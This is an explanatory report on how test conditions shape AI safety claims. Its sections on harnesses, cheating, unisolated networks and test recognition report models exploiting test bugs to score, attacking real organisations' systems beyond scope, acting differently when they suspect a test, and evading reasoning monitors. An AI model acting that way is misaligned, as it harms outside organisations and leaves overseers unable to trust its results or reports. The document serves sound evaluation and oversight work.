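Averaged over both phrasings, 10.7% of answers were unsafe with or without the image. The image coincided with fewer unsafe answers to one phrasing and more to the other, but this could be chance, because the differences between phrasings were not statistically significant and each cell contains at most 200 answers. A content filter on the service hosting GPT-5 also blocked some of its answers, so the test partly measured that filter. The effect on usefulness was clearer. The share of answers that were both safe and useful fell from about two-thirds with text to under half with images, partly because some downloadable models gave very short replies.

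*SameFact* (2026) has firmer evidence of an interaction, although not between the four attributes here. It tests two features of the interface, labelled "choice" and "frame", in combination and measures how sensitive a model's first action is. For a Mistral model, changing the frame raised this measure by 24.9 points under one setting of "choice" and lowered it by 3.1 under the other. The difference of 28 points has a 95% interval of about 23 to 33. Testing the frame under only one setting of "choice" would not have revealed this interaction.

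The effect of a safety measure can also depend on the language. *Alignment Backfire* (2026) tests five levels of a safety intervention in each of 16 languages, using simulated groups of ten AI agents, and reports that the intervention's effect reverses in some languages. Even with only two factors, this design needed 80 combinations and 1,174 runs, so a developer can't expect to test every combination of conditions in a declaration.

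None of these studies tests different languages at different context lengths. The hospital could therefore have good results for long English records and short Polish notes and still not know how the model would handle 60 pages of Polish.

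## Evaluations that depended on tools, test software and isolation

The hospital's model would also have to search a database, which it can do only through its harness, the software around the model. The harness, scoring rule, network connections and safeguards can each change a test result as much as the language or the context length can. In four evaluations published between June and September 2026, anyone who didn't know one of these conditions could easily have misread the result.

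### Two scores for the same model

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of turn-based puzzle games without instructions, so a model has to work out the rules and the goal by playing. The score compares its play with a human baseline. In September 2026, ARC Prize, which runs the benchmark, published two scores for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on the same day, 62.7% and 99.9%. The scores came from two different harnesses, the software that connects the model to the games. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* explains that the harnesses differed in what they kept from one request to the next.

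The Standard harness carries forward only the notes that the model chooses to keep. The Provider Adapter harness also preserves the model's hidden reasoning, and it uses *compaction*, which summarises a conversation that has grown too long. The headline scores came from different settings for reasoning effort as well, so a fair comparison has to hold that setting fixed:

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
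|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

Reasoning effort greatly affected scores under the Standard harness, but more effort did not always raise them, since "low" scored below "none". Effort made little difference under the Provider Adapter. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that Astra did far better with no reasoning effort under the adapter than with maximum effort under the Standard harness.

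OpenAI had already complained about the official harness in July. Its *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that an older model, GPT-5.6 Sol, went from 13.3% to 38.3% on the public games when OpenAI staff kept its reasoning and turned on compaction. The official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every move, so the model had to work out the game again each time. Once the history passed 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest messages. OpenAI benefits from higher scores, but ARC Prize's own runs with Astra confirm that these settings can affect scores a great deal.

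According to TNW, many people compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, although only the second score came from the Standard harness. TNW's own launch coverage made the same mistake. With the Standard harness for both models, the improvement is still big but much smaller, from 7.8% to 62.7%.

Both scores are correct. ARC Prize uses the Standard harness to compare models from different companies through the same minimal interface, while OpenAI wants tests to match the settings in its products. The second kind of test would be more informative for a customer choosing a product. It would also be more informative for anyone assessing a claim that a model is incapable of something dangerous, because such a claim has to hold with the best harness users can get. The margin for better software in Buhl and colleagues' sample safety case may therefore have to be large. For Astra at maximum effort,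 a different way of handling memory added 36 points without any change to the model.

### Three ways to count cheating

The scoring rule can matter even more than the harness. METR, an organisation that evaluates leading models, measures a model's *50% time horizon*, which is the length of task, in the time a skilled person would need, that the model completes half the time. In June, METR (2026) tried to measure it for GPT-5.6 Sol on a set of software tasks, but the model kept cheating, which METR defines as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that the task disallows. For example, it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. METR detected more cheating in GPT-5.6 Sol than in any other public model it had tested with the same kind of harness.

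| How METR counts a cheating attempt | Time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| As a failure (its standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Not at all | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As a success | More than 270 hours | Not given |

One set of attempts can produce such different results depending on how the evaluator treats cheating. Suppose a model tries ten long tasks, solves three honestly, cheats on four and fails three. Its success rate is 30% if cheating counts as failure and 70% if it counts as success. If the evaluator discards the four attempts that involved cheating, the rate is three out of six, or 50%.

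Each rule has a flaw. Counting a cheating attempt as a failure can understate the model's ability, because the model might have been able to solve the task honestly. Counting it as a success gives the model credit for finding a weakness in the test. Discarding such attempts left METR with no data for several of the long tasks that were most informative.

METR doesn't consider any of the three figures robust. It relied instead on other benchmark scores, which OpenAI had shared, and on the long-term trend to conclude that GPT-5.6 Sol was not far ahead of other leading models. A declaration that gave only "11.3 hours" would leave all of this out. It should state the rule for cheating and, when the rule matters this much, the results under the alternatives. METR also believes that the harness's prompts and the exact wording of a task can affect how often a model cheats, which is another reason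 to publish them.

### A test environment that was connected

METR's figures come with an accurate description of the test, but the description was wrong in some of Anthropic's cybersecurity evaluations. Anthropic told its Claude models that they were in a simulation without internet access, and asked them to break into a fictional company's network and retrieve hidden information. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) discloses that the internet connection was open, because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the company that ran the test environments. In three incidents, models gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems.

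Here the stated condition was false from the start. The driving equivalent would be a car that its manufacturer had certified for dry roads but that left the factory in the rain without a rain sensor. Anyone who read "simulated network, no internet" would have considered the test low-risk. The results also become doubtful, because a model with internet access can look things up, which makes some tasks easier.

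Before the first run, an engineer might have caught the error simply by trying to reach an outside website from the test machine. One failed attempt wouldn't prove isolation because a machine can have several routes out, so Anthropic recommends validating all of them. It also recommends monitoring the evaluation logs live, which would have worked later, after a model had connected. Each run involved roughly 10 to 34 hours of active work, so there was time for that.

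The wording of the prompt mattered as well. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) asks testing partners to phrase boundaries as instructions, such as "You should not access the internet", instead of as claims about the environment. An instruction still applies if someone has misconfigured the network, whereas a claim that there is no internet access becomes false and can lead a model to conclude that a real website is part of the simulation.

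Anthropic first said that the models had believed the internet was simulated, and that the incidents were closer to an operational failure than to a fault in the models. It revised this account in a later, longer assessment, concluding that the models' reasoning was biased towards treating the internet as simulated despite considerable evidence that it was real, and that Anthropic had relied too much on what the models wrote about their beliefs.

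Anthropic reached this view partly by rerunning models from midway through an incident with edited evidence. When it added clues that the attack was unauthorised, Claude Opus 4.7 went ahead much less often. Stronger signs that the environment was real made Claude Mythos 5 more likely to acknowledge possible harm, but didn't meaningfully change what it did until the evidence was unambiguous. A more accurate prompt might therefore have helped with Opus 4.7 but done little for Mythos 5, so the network itself has to be closed.

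In July, Anthropic noted that the newest of its models involved in the three incidents stopped once it realised its target was real. In most reruns, the same model continued the attack, so it may have stopped the first time by luck.

### Which products the British tests describe

Between 25 and 28 July 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests leading models, ran seven models on two simulated networks, 122 times in all. To measure the models at their best, it deliberately gave them internet access to download tools and switched off the developers' *cyber classifiers*, which normally block dangerous cyber requests. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, agents went beyond the scope of the test on the live internet in 10 of the runs, and some of their actions targeted real people and organisations. AISI found no evidence of resulting harm.

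AISI counted 19 such actions, 17 by Claude Mythos 5 and two by GPT-5.6 Sol. These totals can mislead without the number of runs, as Lin and colleagues describe for crash counts without mileage. Mythos 5 went out of scope in 9 of 43 runs (21%) and GPT-5.6 Sol in 1 of 35 (3%), with both of its actions in that one run.

Even these rates are uncertain, because the runs weren't fully independent. One agent left accounts and other material online, which later agents found and used. An evaluator who wants to treat 43 runs as separate observations has to isolate them from one another, and a declaration could easily omit that condition.

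In some runs, the task was faulty because the prompt put the route to the intended solution off limits. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 tried to attack the forbidden route in 7 of 10 runs with these instructions. But AISI also saw out-of-scope actions in runs where the agent had what it needed, so the faulty prompts don't fully explain the behavior. According to OpenAI, the prompt identified the networks in scope and named several systems as out of scope. It didn't specify how the agents could use the internet.

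These results may not apply to what customers can use, because they do not measure GPT-5.6 Sol with its cyber classifiers on or Claude Fable 5, a version with safeguards that Anthropic offers more widely. Anthropic found that Fable 5's classifiers would have blocked the three incidents it disclosed in July. This is encouraging, but the finding comes from the developer's own tests and concerns different incidents from AISI's.

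Mythos 5 is a less clear case. AISI considers none of the tested configurations commercially available. Anthropic went further, calling the conditions "not representative of any of our production models" in a statement quoted in Financial Express' *How Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol deceived cybersecurity tests*. But Anthropic also supplies Mythos 5 to selected partners, and it says this version "likewise runs without cyber safeguards". A partner who gave it a hard cybersecurity task, open internet access and no live monitoring would come close to AISI's conditions.

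AISI's results are therefore relevant to those partners, though they don't predict how often such behaviour would occur in ordinary work. For Fable 5, the results mainly show how much depends on the classifiers. A declaration has to name both the product and its safeguards, because "tested on Mythos 5" is ambiguous even to a reader who knows which model that is.

### Refusals in chat and with tools

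None of these cases shows whether tools by themselves make a model less likely to refuse. In the cybersecurity tests, the models were told to attack a network, so a model that refused would not have taken the test. To isolate the effect of tools, evaluators would need to give one model the same harmful requests first in chat and then with tools, while keeping the system prompt and safeguards the same.

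Scoring would have to differ between chat and agent evaluations. In chat, the harm is in the text of the answer, which a grader can read. An agent can write a refusal after it has sent the requested email, or agree to a request and then fail to carry it out. Evaluators would need to count attempted actions, completed actions and written refusals separately. They would also need harmless tasks of similar difficulty, as in Hadeliya and colleagues' tests of long inputs, to check that the agent can do the work.

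A developer that hasn't made this comparison shouldn't apply a refusal rate measured in chat to an agent. At the hospital, a model that declines to reveal one patient's details to another in conversation may still include them in a search query to the database tool, and a chat test can't detect this.

### When a model recognises a test

Evaluators can list the tools and close the network, but they can't control how a model interprets its situation. If a model behaves differently when it recognises a test, then "not in a test" is a condition that affects its behaviour, and hardly any evaluation meets that condition even though every real use does.

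The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* cites Anthropic's finding that Claude Mythos Preview, an earlier model, privately considered that it might be in a test in about 29% of transcripts from its main behavioural tests. It did so especially often in scenarios where a misleading result would matter most, such as those about resisting shutdown.

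This figure measures recognition of a test, which doesn't necessarily change how a model acts. The figure may also be too low if it depends on the model's written reasoning, since models don't always write down everything relevant.

A model that suspects it is in a test might be more careful because it thinks someone is watching, or less careful because it thinks nothing is real. Carelessness of this kind may have affected the results when Anthropic ran newer models in a simulated copy of the Mythos 5 incident. Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action roughly 80% of the time, while Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1 did so roughly 30% of the time. The newer models acted harmfully only after stating, correctly, that the environment was simulated, so the 30% figure might overstate how often they would harm a real company.

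In AISI's comparison, newer models misbehaved far less than Mythos 5. Anthropic thinks better training may be part of the reason. According to XenoSpectrum, AISI can't rule out that the newer models were cautious because they recognised the evaluation. If so, the improvement could partly disappear in real use. METR said in June that it could become more concerned if future models show much less bad behaviour, because the models might have learned to avoid detection.

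The reruns of the Mythos 5 incident are better evidence about cause and effect, because Anthropic changed only the signs that the situation was real. They suggest that moderate changes in those signs had little effect on this model's actions. But they come from one incident, so they don't establish what would happen with other models or tasks.

A developer can still usefully declare how often the model mentioned a possible test, the method used to count these mentions, and whether the results differed between transcripts with and without them. That comparison needs caution, because the model is probably more likely to mention a test in some scenarios than in others, and those scenarios may also be more likely to elicit misbehavior. Even with this information, the declaration can't guarantee how the model will behave with users who aren't testing it.

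### Verifying and recording the conditions

Evaluators control most other conditions, so they can check them before a test and record them during it. A statement of conditions written from a test plan describes what the evaluators intended, and it can be wrong for months, as the open connection in Anthropic's evaluations shows. The earliest incident dates from January 2026, and Anthropic began looking for such cases only in July, after OpenAI disclosed a breach by its own models.

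Without reliable records, it is also hard to find out afterwards which results a mistake affected. Anthropic first reviewed about 141,000 transcripts, but the review missed a set of runs with internet access, one of which contained a fourth incident. Anthropic then scanned roughly 481 million transcripts for signs of an internet connection and had Claude review the 9.2 million it flagged. A log of each test machine's network connections would have made this search much easier.

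Someone also has to look at the records in time. At AISI, the out-of-scope behaviour began on 25 July, but general security monitoring did not flag unusual data leaving a test system until 28 July. Staff ended all the runs within an hour of the alert. AISI is now introducing monitoring designed to cover evaluations while they run.

The table combines measures that Anthropic and AISI have adopted with some that follow from the other cases.

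| Condition | Check before the test | Record during the test |
|---|---|---|
| Harness | Inspect what the model receives after each action | Software version, memory settings and reasoning effort |
| Scoring | Fix the rule for cheating in advance | Every suspected attempt, with results under other rules |
| Isolation | Try every route to the internet from the test machine | All network connections, and anything left for later runs |
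| Safeguards | Send a request that the classifier should block | Which classifiers were on and what they blocked |
| Task | Solve it by the intended route | The exact prompt, including what is out of scope |

These checks have to be repeated because a correct configuration can change between evaluations. Anthropic now wants its partners to verify isolation before each evaluation. It also asks them to have the model under test try to escape the environment, under close supervision and without internet access.

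The records should come from sources that don't depend on the model's own account of what it is doing, such as logs of network traffic. Anthropic tested new monitors that read a model's reasoning after the fact and found they would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because the model's reasoning led them to treat the environment as simulated.

A published declaration doesn't let outsiders inspect a developer's test machines, so they need access to the records or an assessor who has that access. Anthropic has signed an agreement that gives METR access to its transcripts, including some from outside the period of the incidents, and lets employees share confidential information. METR had less freedom with GPT-5.6 Sol because it needed OpenAI's approval to publish its findings. The approval process didn't change METR's conclusions, but METR warns readers not to treat that evaluation as formal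 oversight.

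## What reporting rules ask for and what one system card states

Few people see a developer's test logs, so everyone else depends on what the developer publishes. For a leading model, this is usually a *system card* (or model report), a long document released with the model that describes its tests and their results. The hospital would have to look there to learn which languages a developer had tested refusals in. Developers largely decide which conditions to include, but they can draw on the European Union's Code of Practice, a reporting standard called STREAM, and draft guidance from NIST, the US standards institute.

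### The EU Code of Practice

The EU's AI Act imposes duties on companies that provide general-purpose AI models, and additional ones if a model poses *systemic risk*, which roughly means a risk of harm on a very large scale. The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) offers a way to meet these duties, and its Safety and Security chapter covers the additional ones. Signatories must give the Commission's AI Office a Safety and Security Model Report before putting a model with systemic risk on the market. According to a summary by the law firm BCLP, *The EU's General Purpose AI Code of Practice*, this report must contain "details of systemic risk identification, analysis and mitigations".

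Two of the chapter's topics directly concern test conditions. One is *elicitation*, the work evaluators do to get a model's best performance, for example by improving the prompt or adding tools. The other is how well a test matches the expected context of use. A single test can't always achieve both. If most customers will use a model as a chat assistant with one search tool, a test with that tool matches the expected context, but it may miss what the model can do for someone who connects many more tools to get help with a weapon.

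The Code also has a Transparency chapter, which covers general-purpose models more widely. Signatories commit to "drawing up and keeping up-to-date model documentation" and to informing companies that want to build the model into their own systems (European Commission, 2025). The hospital's software supplier might therefore learn more about the model than the hospital can find in public sources.

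The Code is still voluntary in December 2026. In a statement reproduced by the Future of Life Institute, the experts who led the drafting of its safety chapter call it "a voluntary tool" for complying with the Act. The Act's duties still apply to developers that decline to sign. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, suggested in 2025 that the chapter might indicate the norms that will shape expectations worldwide. The Code is weaker than R185, which requires approval before sale, because the AI Office only receives a report.

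### The STREAM checklist

McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025), in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, propose a checklist for reporting benchmarks that measure whether a model could help someone misuse chemistry or biology. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule. They consulted 23 experts from governments, universities, civil society and AI companies, and provide a three-page template for developers. The checklist covers only how a test is reported, so a badly designed test could get full marks if its developer described it well.

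Three of its questions nearly amount to a list of conditions. They ask whether the report specifies "the exact model version(s) tested", "the safety mitigations active during testing", and the elicitation techniques "in sufficient detail". Others ask for the number of test items and runs, a description of any AI grader, including whether it was compared with other graders, and results from "alternative testing conditions".

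The checklist doesn't mention language or context length. A developer could describe them under elicitation, but many evaluators test in English by default and may not think of it as a condition. Leaving out the language matters little for a weapons benchmark, because most models probably perform best in English and someone misusing the model can translate. It would matter much more in a report on refusals, because models often refuse less in other languages.

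McCaslin and colleagues wrote the checklist because they found that model reports often omit basic details. When a model scores low, readers often can't tell whether it lacked the ability, the evaluators didn't try hard enough, or safeguards lowered the score. Developers also modify published benchmarks. For its report on the model o3, for instance, OpenAI turned a biology benchmark's multiple-choice questions into open-ended ones to make the test harder and more realistic. This may well have improved the test, but outsiders can't compare the new score with older ones unless they know exactly what changed.

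*What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed et al., 2025) then compared the checklist with the spring 2025 reports on o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. These reports were among the most detailed available, so the comparison describes better-than-average practice at the time. Reed also co-wrote STREAM, so the study isn't an independent check on whether the checklist has the right questions.

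STREAM has no legal force. It is a researchers' proposal, and its authors call it version 1 and expect to revise it.

### NIST's draft and the gap for refusals

NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* announced the initial public draft of AI 800-2 and invited comments until 31 March 2026. NIST doesn't seem to have published a later version. Even a final version would be for "voluntary adoption".

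The draft starts with the purpose of the evaluation. Practice 1.1 is to define clear objectives, and Practice 1.2 is to choose benchmarks that meet them, according to a comment from Princeton University researchers. Lin and colleagues similarly advise starting with the claim and working out the evidence it needs. But the draft "focuses on using these evaluations to measure model capabilities", and mentions only that many of its practices also apply to other properties. The Princeton researchers urged NIST to widen the scope, arguing that accuracy alone isn't a sufficient objective and that evaluators should also measure reliability.

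Other guidance doesn't fill the gap. NAAIMES (2026), a best-practice document on the website of Singapore's AI Safety Institute, covers automated evaluations but explicitly excludes refusal tests. It also leaves out agent evaluations and refers readers to NIST's draft and other documents for advice on how to design the harness and configure the isolated test environment.

| Instrument | Main subject | Conditions it covers | Status in December 2026 |
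|---|---|---|---|
| EU Code, Safety and Security chapter | Systemic risks | Elicitation; match with the expected context of use | Voluntary way to comply with a binding law |
| STREAM | Chemical and biological benchmarks | Model version, active safeguards, elicitation, runs, alternative conditions | Researchers' proposal without legal force |
| NIST AI 800-2 | Automated benchmarks, mainly of capabilities | Objectives, choice of benchmark, harness design | Draft of voluntary guidance |

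Of all safety claims, ordinary customers probably rely most on "the model refuses harmful requests", yet it seems to have the least specific reporting guidance. The best general advice comes from the Canadian government. ISED's *What information should AI evaluators share?* recommends that evaluators clearly state the intent of an evaluation and "the context(s) of use it is meant to inform". Evaluators could already apply this to refusals, but they would still have to decide which attributes make up a context.

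### Reading one card as a declaration

Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September 2026. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for this model opens with an executive summary that contains the main safety claims, and many customers will stop there. The summary can be read as if it were a domain declaration, but the chapters after it are more detailed and may well include conditions missing from the summary.

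The first evaluation measures how the model responds to harmful requests. Anthropic reports that the model's "single-turn harmless response rate was slightly lower" than that of its predecessor, Claude Opus 5, mainly on requests about illegal substances. In multi-turn conversations, the model handled requests about biological weapons better than its predecessor did, and requests about surveillance and influence operations worse.

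The second concerns chemical and biological weapons. Anthropic treats the model as having "CB-1" capabilities, which means it could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon. Anthropic does not treat it as having "CB-2" capabilities, which would mean it could replace the rare experts whose scarcity limits the development of new weapons.

The table records what the card's passages on these two evaluations contain, with page numbers. "Not given" means only that the condition is missing from those passages.

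| Condition | Response to harmful requests | Chemical and biological capability |
|---|---|---|
| Model version | Partly stated: product name, no training snapshot (p. 2) | Partly stated: product name, no training snapshot (p. 2) |
| Language | Not given (pp. 2–3) | Not given (p. 2) |
| System prompt | Not given (pp. 2–3) | Not given (p. 2) |
| Input type | Not given (pp. 2–3) | Not given (p. 2) |
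| Tools | Not given (pp. 2–3) | Not given (p. 2) |
| Context length | Partly stated: one turn or several, no token count (pp. 2–3) | Not given (p. 2) |
| Sampling effort | Not given (pp. 2–3) | Not given (p. 2) |
| Safeguards | Not given (pp. 2–3) | Partly stated: those on the released product, not those in the tests (p. 2) |

*Sampling effort* here means how many attempts the model gets and how much reasoning it does in each. The refusal passage also lacks the rate. A customer who doesn't know how Opus 5 did can't turn "slightly lower" than Opus 5 into a safety claim.

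A developer can fill some of these gaps with one general sentence. Three weeks earlier, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 included a default rule that its evaluations use the final snapshots unless otherwise specified (p. 12). The two products share one underlying model with different safeguards, and Anthropic promises to name the one it tested each time. This settles the model version for dozens of tests. Anthropic's statement in the same card that "output quality varies by language" (p. 11) is much less useful, because a Polish hospital can't tell from it whether Polish is one of the weaker languages or whether refusals vary too.

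Anthropic also found that safety instructions in the system prompt of claude.ai, its own chat service, improved how Mythos 5.1 handled harmful requests (p. 3). A company that writes its own system prompt can't assume it will get the same improvement. If something similar is true of Opus 5.5, the missing "system prompt" entry in the table matters a great deal.

Anthropic's summary is more precise about agents. Anthropic tested Opus 5.5 in coding and computer-use settings "without the additional safeguards we apply in production" (p. 3). Of the models compared, Opus 5.5 helped most often with benign and dual-use security tasks and refused malicious requests least often. In Gupta and Tanwisuth's terms, the model seems to have a lower overall tendency to refuse. Without the rates, readers can't tell whether it also became worse at distinguishing malicious requests from benign and dual-use ones.

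### The product and the tested model

Customers don't use Opus 5.5 in the form that Anthropic tested in those agent evaluations. According to Help Net Security's *Claude Opus 5.5 cuts costs and adds safeguards for autonomous AI* (2026), Anthropic reroutes most cybersecurity tasks to an older model, Opus 4.8. A customer who sends such a task to "Opus 5.5" will usually get the older model's answer, so "model version" can depend on the subject of the request. A classifier also screens coding agents' actions before those actions run.

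Some conditions differ between customers. A feature called preserved thinking prevents users from editing what the model wrote earlier, but it applies only to developer accounts created on or after 31 August 2026. Anthropic introduced it to make the model harder to copy. It could also matter for safety tests, because someone who can rewrite the model's earlier answers has an extra way to manipulate its next one. If a tester reports only "access through the API", the interface for developers, readers can't tell whether the feature applied.

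Other conditions change over time. Anthropic says the cautious setting of its cyber safeguards is temporary while it works to make them block fewer harmless requests (p. 2). A result measured with these safeguards needs a date, because a later customer may get a different setting under the same product name.

Claims also tend to lose their conditions as they are repeated. *Prompt injection* is an attack that hides instructions in material the model reads, such as a web page. In the card, Anthropic reports that Opus 5.5 "performed similarly or better than Claude Opus 5" on every prompt injection evaluation it lists (p. 3). Anthropic's launch announcement, *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026), describes the model as "more resistant than Opus 5 to prompt injection". Help Net Security later reported that the model had "stronger defences".

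The same article reports that Opus 5.5 tried to get around its assigned limits about 85% less often than Opus 5 or Mythos 5.1 in one evaluation. That could be a drop from 20% of runs to 3%, or from 0.2% to 0.03%. A company that runs agents unattended overnight would still worry about the first result but probably not the second.

### Why capability claims need a different declaration

The two evaluations support different kinds of claim, and a narrow domain has opposite effects on them, so Anthropic may need to complete the two columns of the table differently.

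A claim about behaviour can take the form

*R*(*D*) ≤ *r*

where *D* is the declared domain, *R*(*D*) is the rate of harmful answers within it, and *r* is the stated limit. If the developer narrows *D* to English text with its own system prompt, the claim covers less, but it can still be true and useful to a customer who stays within those conditions. The evidence should come from the product as customers get it, with the safeguards on.

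A claim that a model lacks a dangerous capability takes the form

*S*(*e*) < *T* for every *e* in *E*

where *E* contains every set-up that a capable misuser could assemble, *S*(*e*) is the model's score with set-up *e*, and *T* is the score at which the capability becomes dangerous. Testers can try only some of these set-ups. A high score in any one of them refutes the claim, while a low score counts for little unless the set-up was about as good as a misuser could manage. If ARC-AGI-3 had been a test of a dangerous skill with a threshold of 80%, GPT-6 Astra would have looked safe with one harness and dangerous with the other.

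The claim that a model is "incapable in English, without tools, in one attempt" is therefore weak even if it is true. A car that obeys its operational design domain won't drive itself in snow, but a misuser who reads that a model is safe without tools will add tools. A capability declaration should state how much help the testers gave the model, and a claim of incapability is stronger when they gave it more.

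The correct entry can therefore differ between the two columns. Safeguards should be on for a behaviour claim and normally off for a capability claim, because a model that refuses to answer can look as if it doesn't know the answer. McCaslin and colleagues warn that reporting results only with safeguards applied makes a model appear less dangerous than it would be if someone bypassed them. Evaluators can go further and use a "helpful-only" version, which the developer makes without safety training. Anthropic did this when it measured how well Opus 5.5 could plan and run a covert influence campaign (p. 3). A refusal rate for that version would be useless to customers because they don't have access to it.

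Anthropic's conclusion on chemical and biological weapons depends on both kinds of claim. Anthropic accepts that Opus 5.5 has CB-1 capabilities, so its safety argument for known weapons has to rest on the biological safeguards rather than on inability, and the relevant evidence is how the protected product behaves. For CB-2, Anthropic argues that the model isn't capable enough, because it shares several weaknesses that Anthropic had considered disqualifying in Mythos 5.1. Readers need to know whether those weaknesses persisted with the best tools and prompts available, because weaknesses that a better harness would remove don't support the claim.

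The length of access is also an evaluation condition. METR (2026) tested Opus 5.5 for its effect on AI research and development, using five tasks and ten business days of access. It asked whether the model would dramatically accelerate this work at Anthropic, and whether AI had already done so while Anthropic was developing the model. Anthropic's researchers have much longer than ten days to learn how to get the most out of the model. METR did not set out to verify compliance with any threshold in Anthropic's policies or to assess the model's alignment. In the card, Anthropic writes that external testing "produced findings consistent with" its own determination (p. 2). This is accurate, but a reader could easily mistake it for independent confirmation that the model is below the threshold.

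A developer can make this standard manageable by specifying the kind of misuser its capability claim covers, rather than trying to test every set-up. CB-1 already does this in part, since it concerns someone with "a basic technical background". The developer could add a budget, a time limit and a list of tools, and then give its testers at least as much. It might exclude further training by the misuser for a hosted model, but not for a downloadable one, which anyone with a copy can retrain.

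Behaviour claims can have this problem too. Someone who wants a harmful answer can rephrase the request until one version works. If a model refuses 99% of attempts and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one harmful answer in 100 tries is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. Real attempts are rarely independent, so the figure is only a rough guide. But a developer whose claim concerns determined misusers should report results for repeated attempts as well as the average, even if the claim covers only its own product.

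### What developers can reasonably withhold

All this disclosure has drawbacks. If a developer publishes the exact prompt that drew dangerous biological advice out of its model, anyone can use that prompt. Published test questions can also end up in the training data of later models, which may then do well because they were trained on the answers.

*Preliminary Reporting Tiers* (2025), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, proposes three tiers for sharing information about biological evaluations. The public gets the models tested, example tasks, key findings and the study's limitations. Trusted networks also get fully specified threat models and in-depth evaluation methods. Specific vulnerabilities and private datasets stay private. Many of these items can move to another tier depending on the results.

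This arrangement is sensible for biology, but it creates a problem for capability claims. Readers need to know how hard the evaluators tried, and much of that information is likely to fall under "in-depth evaluation methods", which the public doesn't get. Public readers would learn that the model failed a test, but not whether it had a fair chance to pass. Reed and colleagues argue that more detailed public reports would let a wider range of experts suggest improvements to the methods. Restricting the details to a trusted network loses part of that benefit.

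McCaslin and colleagues suggest a compromise in which the developer leaves sensitive details out of the report, shows them to an independent third party such as a government AI institute, and includes a statement from that party. The statement needs to be specific to be useful. Readers learn little from "We reviewed the evaluation", but "the testers had web search, custom tools and 50 attempts per task" gives readers the information they need without revealing any prompts.

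Readers also have more reason to trust that nobody softened an awkward finding when an outside evaluator publishes its own report independently of the developer. SecureBio, which assesses biological risks, has sometimes done this, for example on GPT-5.5. For Opus 5.5, by contrast, METR drafted its summary, Anthropic had the opportunity to review and edit it, and METR signed off on the final text.

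Developers also have commercial reasons for secrecy, which outsiders can't easily tell apart from security reasons. McCaslin and colleagues recall that the drug company Merck obscured worrying data about its painkiller Vioxx for five years, exposing many patients to cardiovascular risk. A marked redaction is better than an unmarked omission because readers know that something is missing and can ask an assessor about it. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) contains redactions and a section on their scope.

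Most of the conditions in the table don't need this protection. Disclosing "English text, up to 32,000 tokens, highest reasoning effort, safeguards off" doesn't help anyone build a weapon, and neither does disclosing the model version or the types of tool. The developer can keep secret only the exact attack prompts, detailed threat models and unpublished test items, and show those to an assessor.

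The difficult cases are results that reveal where a safeguard is weak, such as a low refusal rate in one language. The developer could list the languages for which it has good evidence and publish no rates for the others. Attackers may take the missing languages as a hint, but they can try a dozen languages in an afternoon anyway, while a hospital that doesn't know about the gap may never test for it.

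## A worked declaration for an AI assistant

Most of the conditions behind a safety claim are harmless to publish, and they can fit in one table. In the example declaration below, the assistant, the shop that runs it and all the test counts are invented. The shop sells household appliances in ten countries. Its assistant answers questions, searches orders, arranges returns, books repairs and pays small refunds. It uses a hosted model that the shop rents from a developer.

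### The declaration

The shop claims its assistant gives a harmful answer in fewer than 1 in 1,000 conversations. A harmful answer is one that contains dangerous repair advice, reveals another customer's details or pays a refund the customer isn't owed. The evidence is 3,000 test conversations, which staff wrote to match the mix of last year's enquiries. Graders found no harmful answers in them. The declaration is restrictive, so anything it doesn't list is outside the domain.

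| Attribute | Permitted values | Tested values | Evidence | Action outside the range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language | Czech, Dutch, English, French, German, Greek, Italian, Polish, Spanish, Swedish | All except Greek | 1,200 conversations in English, 900 in German, 900 in the other seven | Offer a member of staff |
| System prompt | Three fixed texts: sales, repairs, complaints | The same three | 1,500 sales, 900 repairs, 600 complaints | Refuse to start the conversation |
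| Input type | Typed text, alone or with a photograph, a PDF file or a voice message | All except voice messages | 2,700 text only, 180 with a photograph, 120 with a PDF | Ask the customer to type the question |
| Tools | None; order search alone; order search with returns, repair bookings or refunds up to €50 | All five sets, with refunds on a copy of the order system | 150 conversations with the refund tool | Block the tool |
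| Context length | Up to 100,000 tokens, but above 32,000 only in English and German | Up to 60,000 tokens | 2,940 conversations up to 32,000 tokens, 60 above | Ask for the relevant pages |
| Model version | One dated snapshot | The same snapshot | All 3,000 | Suspend the service until staff repeat the tests |
| Safeguards | Request classifier and refund limit, both on | Both on | All 3,000 | Switch off the tools and offer a member of staff |

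Separate columns for permitted and tested values make the gaps easy to find. The shop permits Greek, voice messages and inputs above 60,000 tokens but has no evidence on any of them, so it should test them or remove them from the domain.

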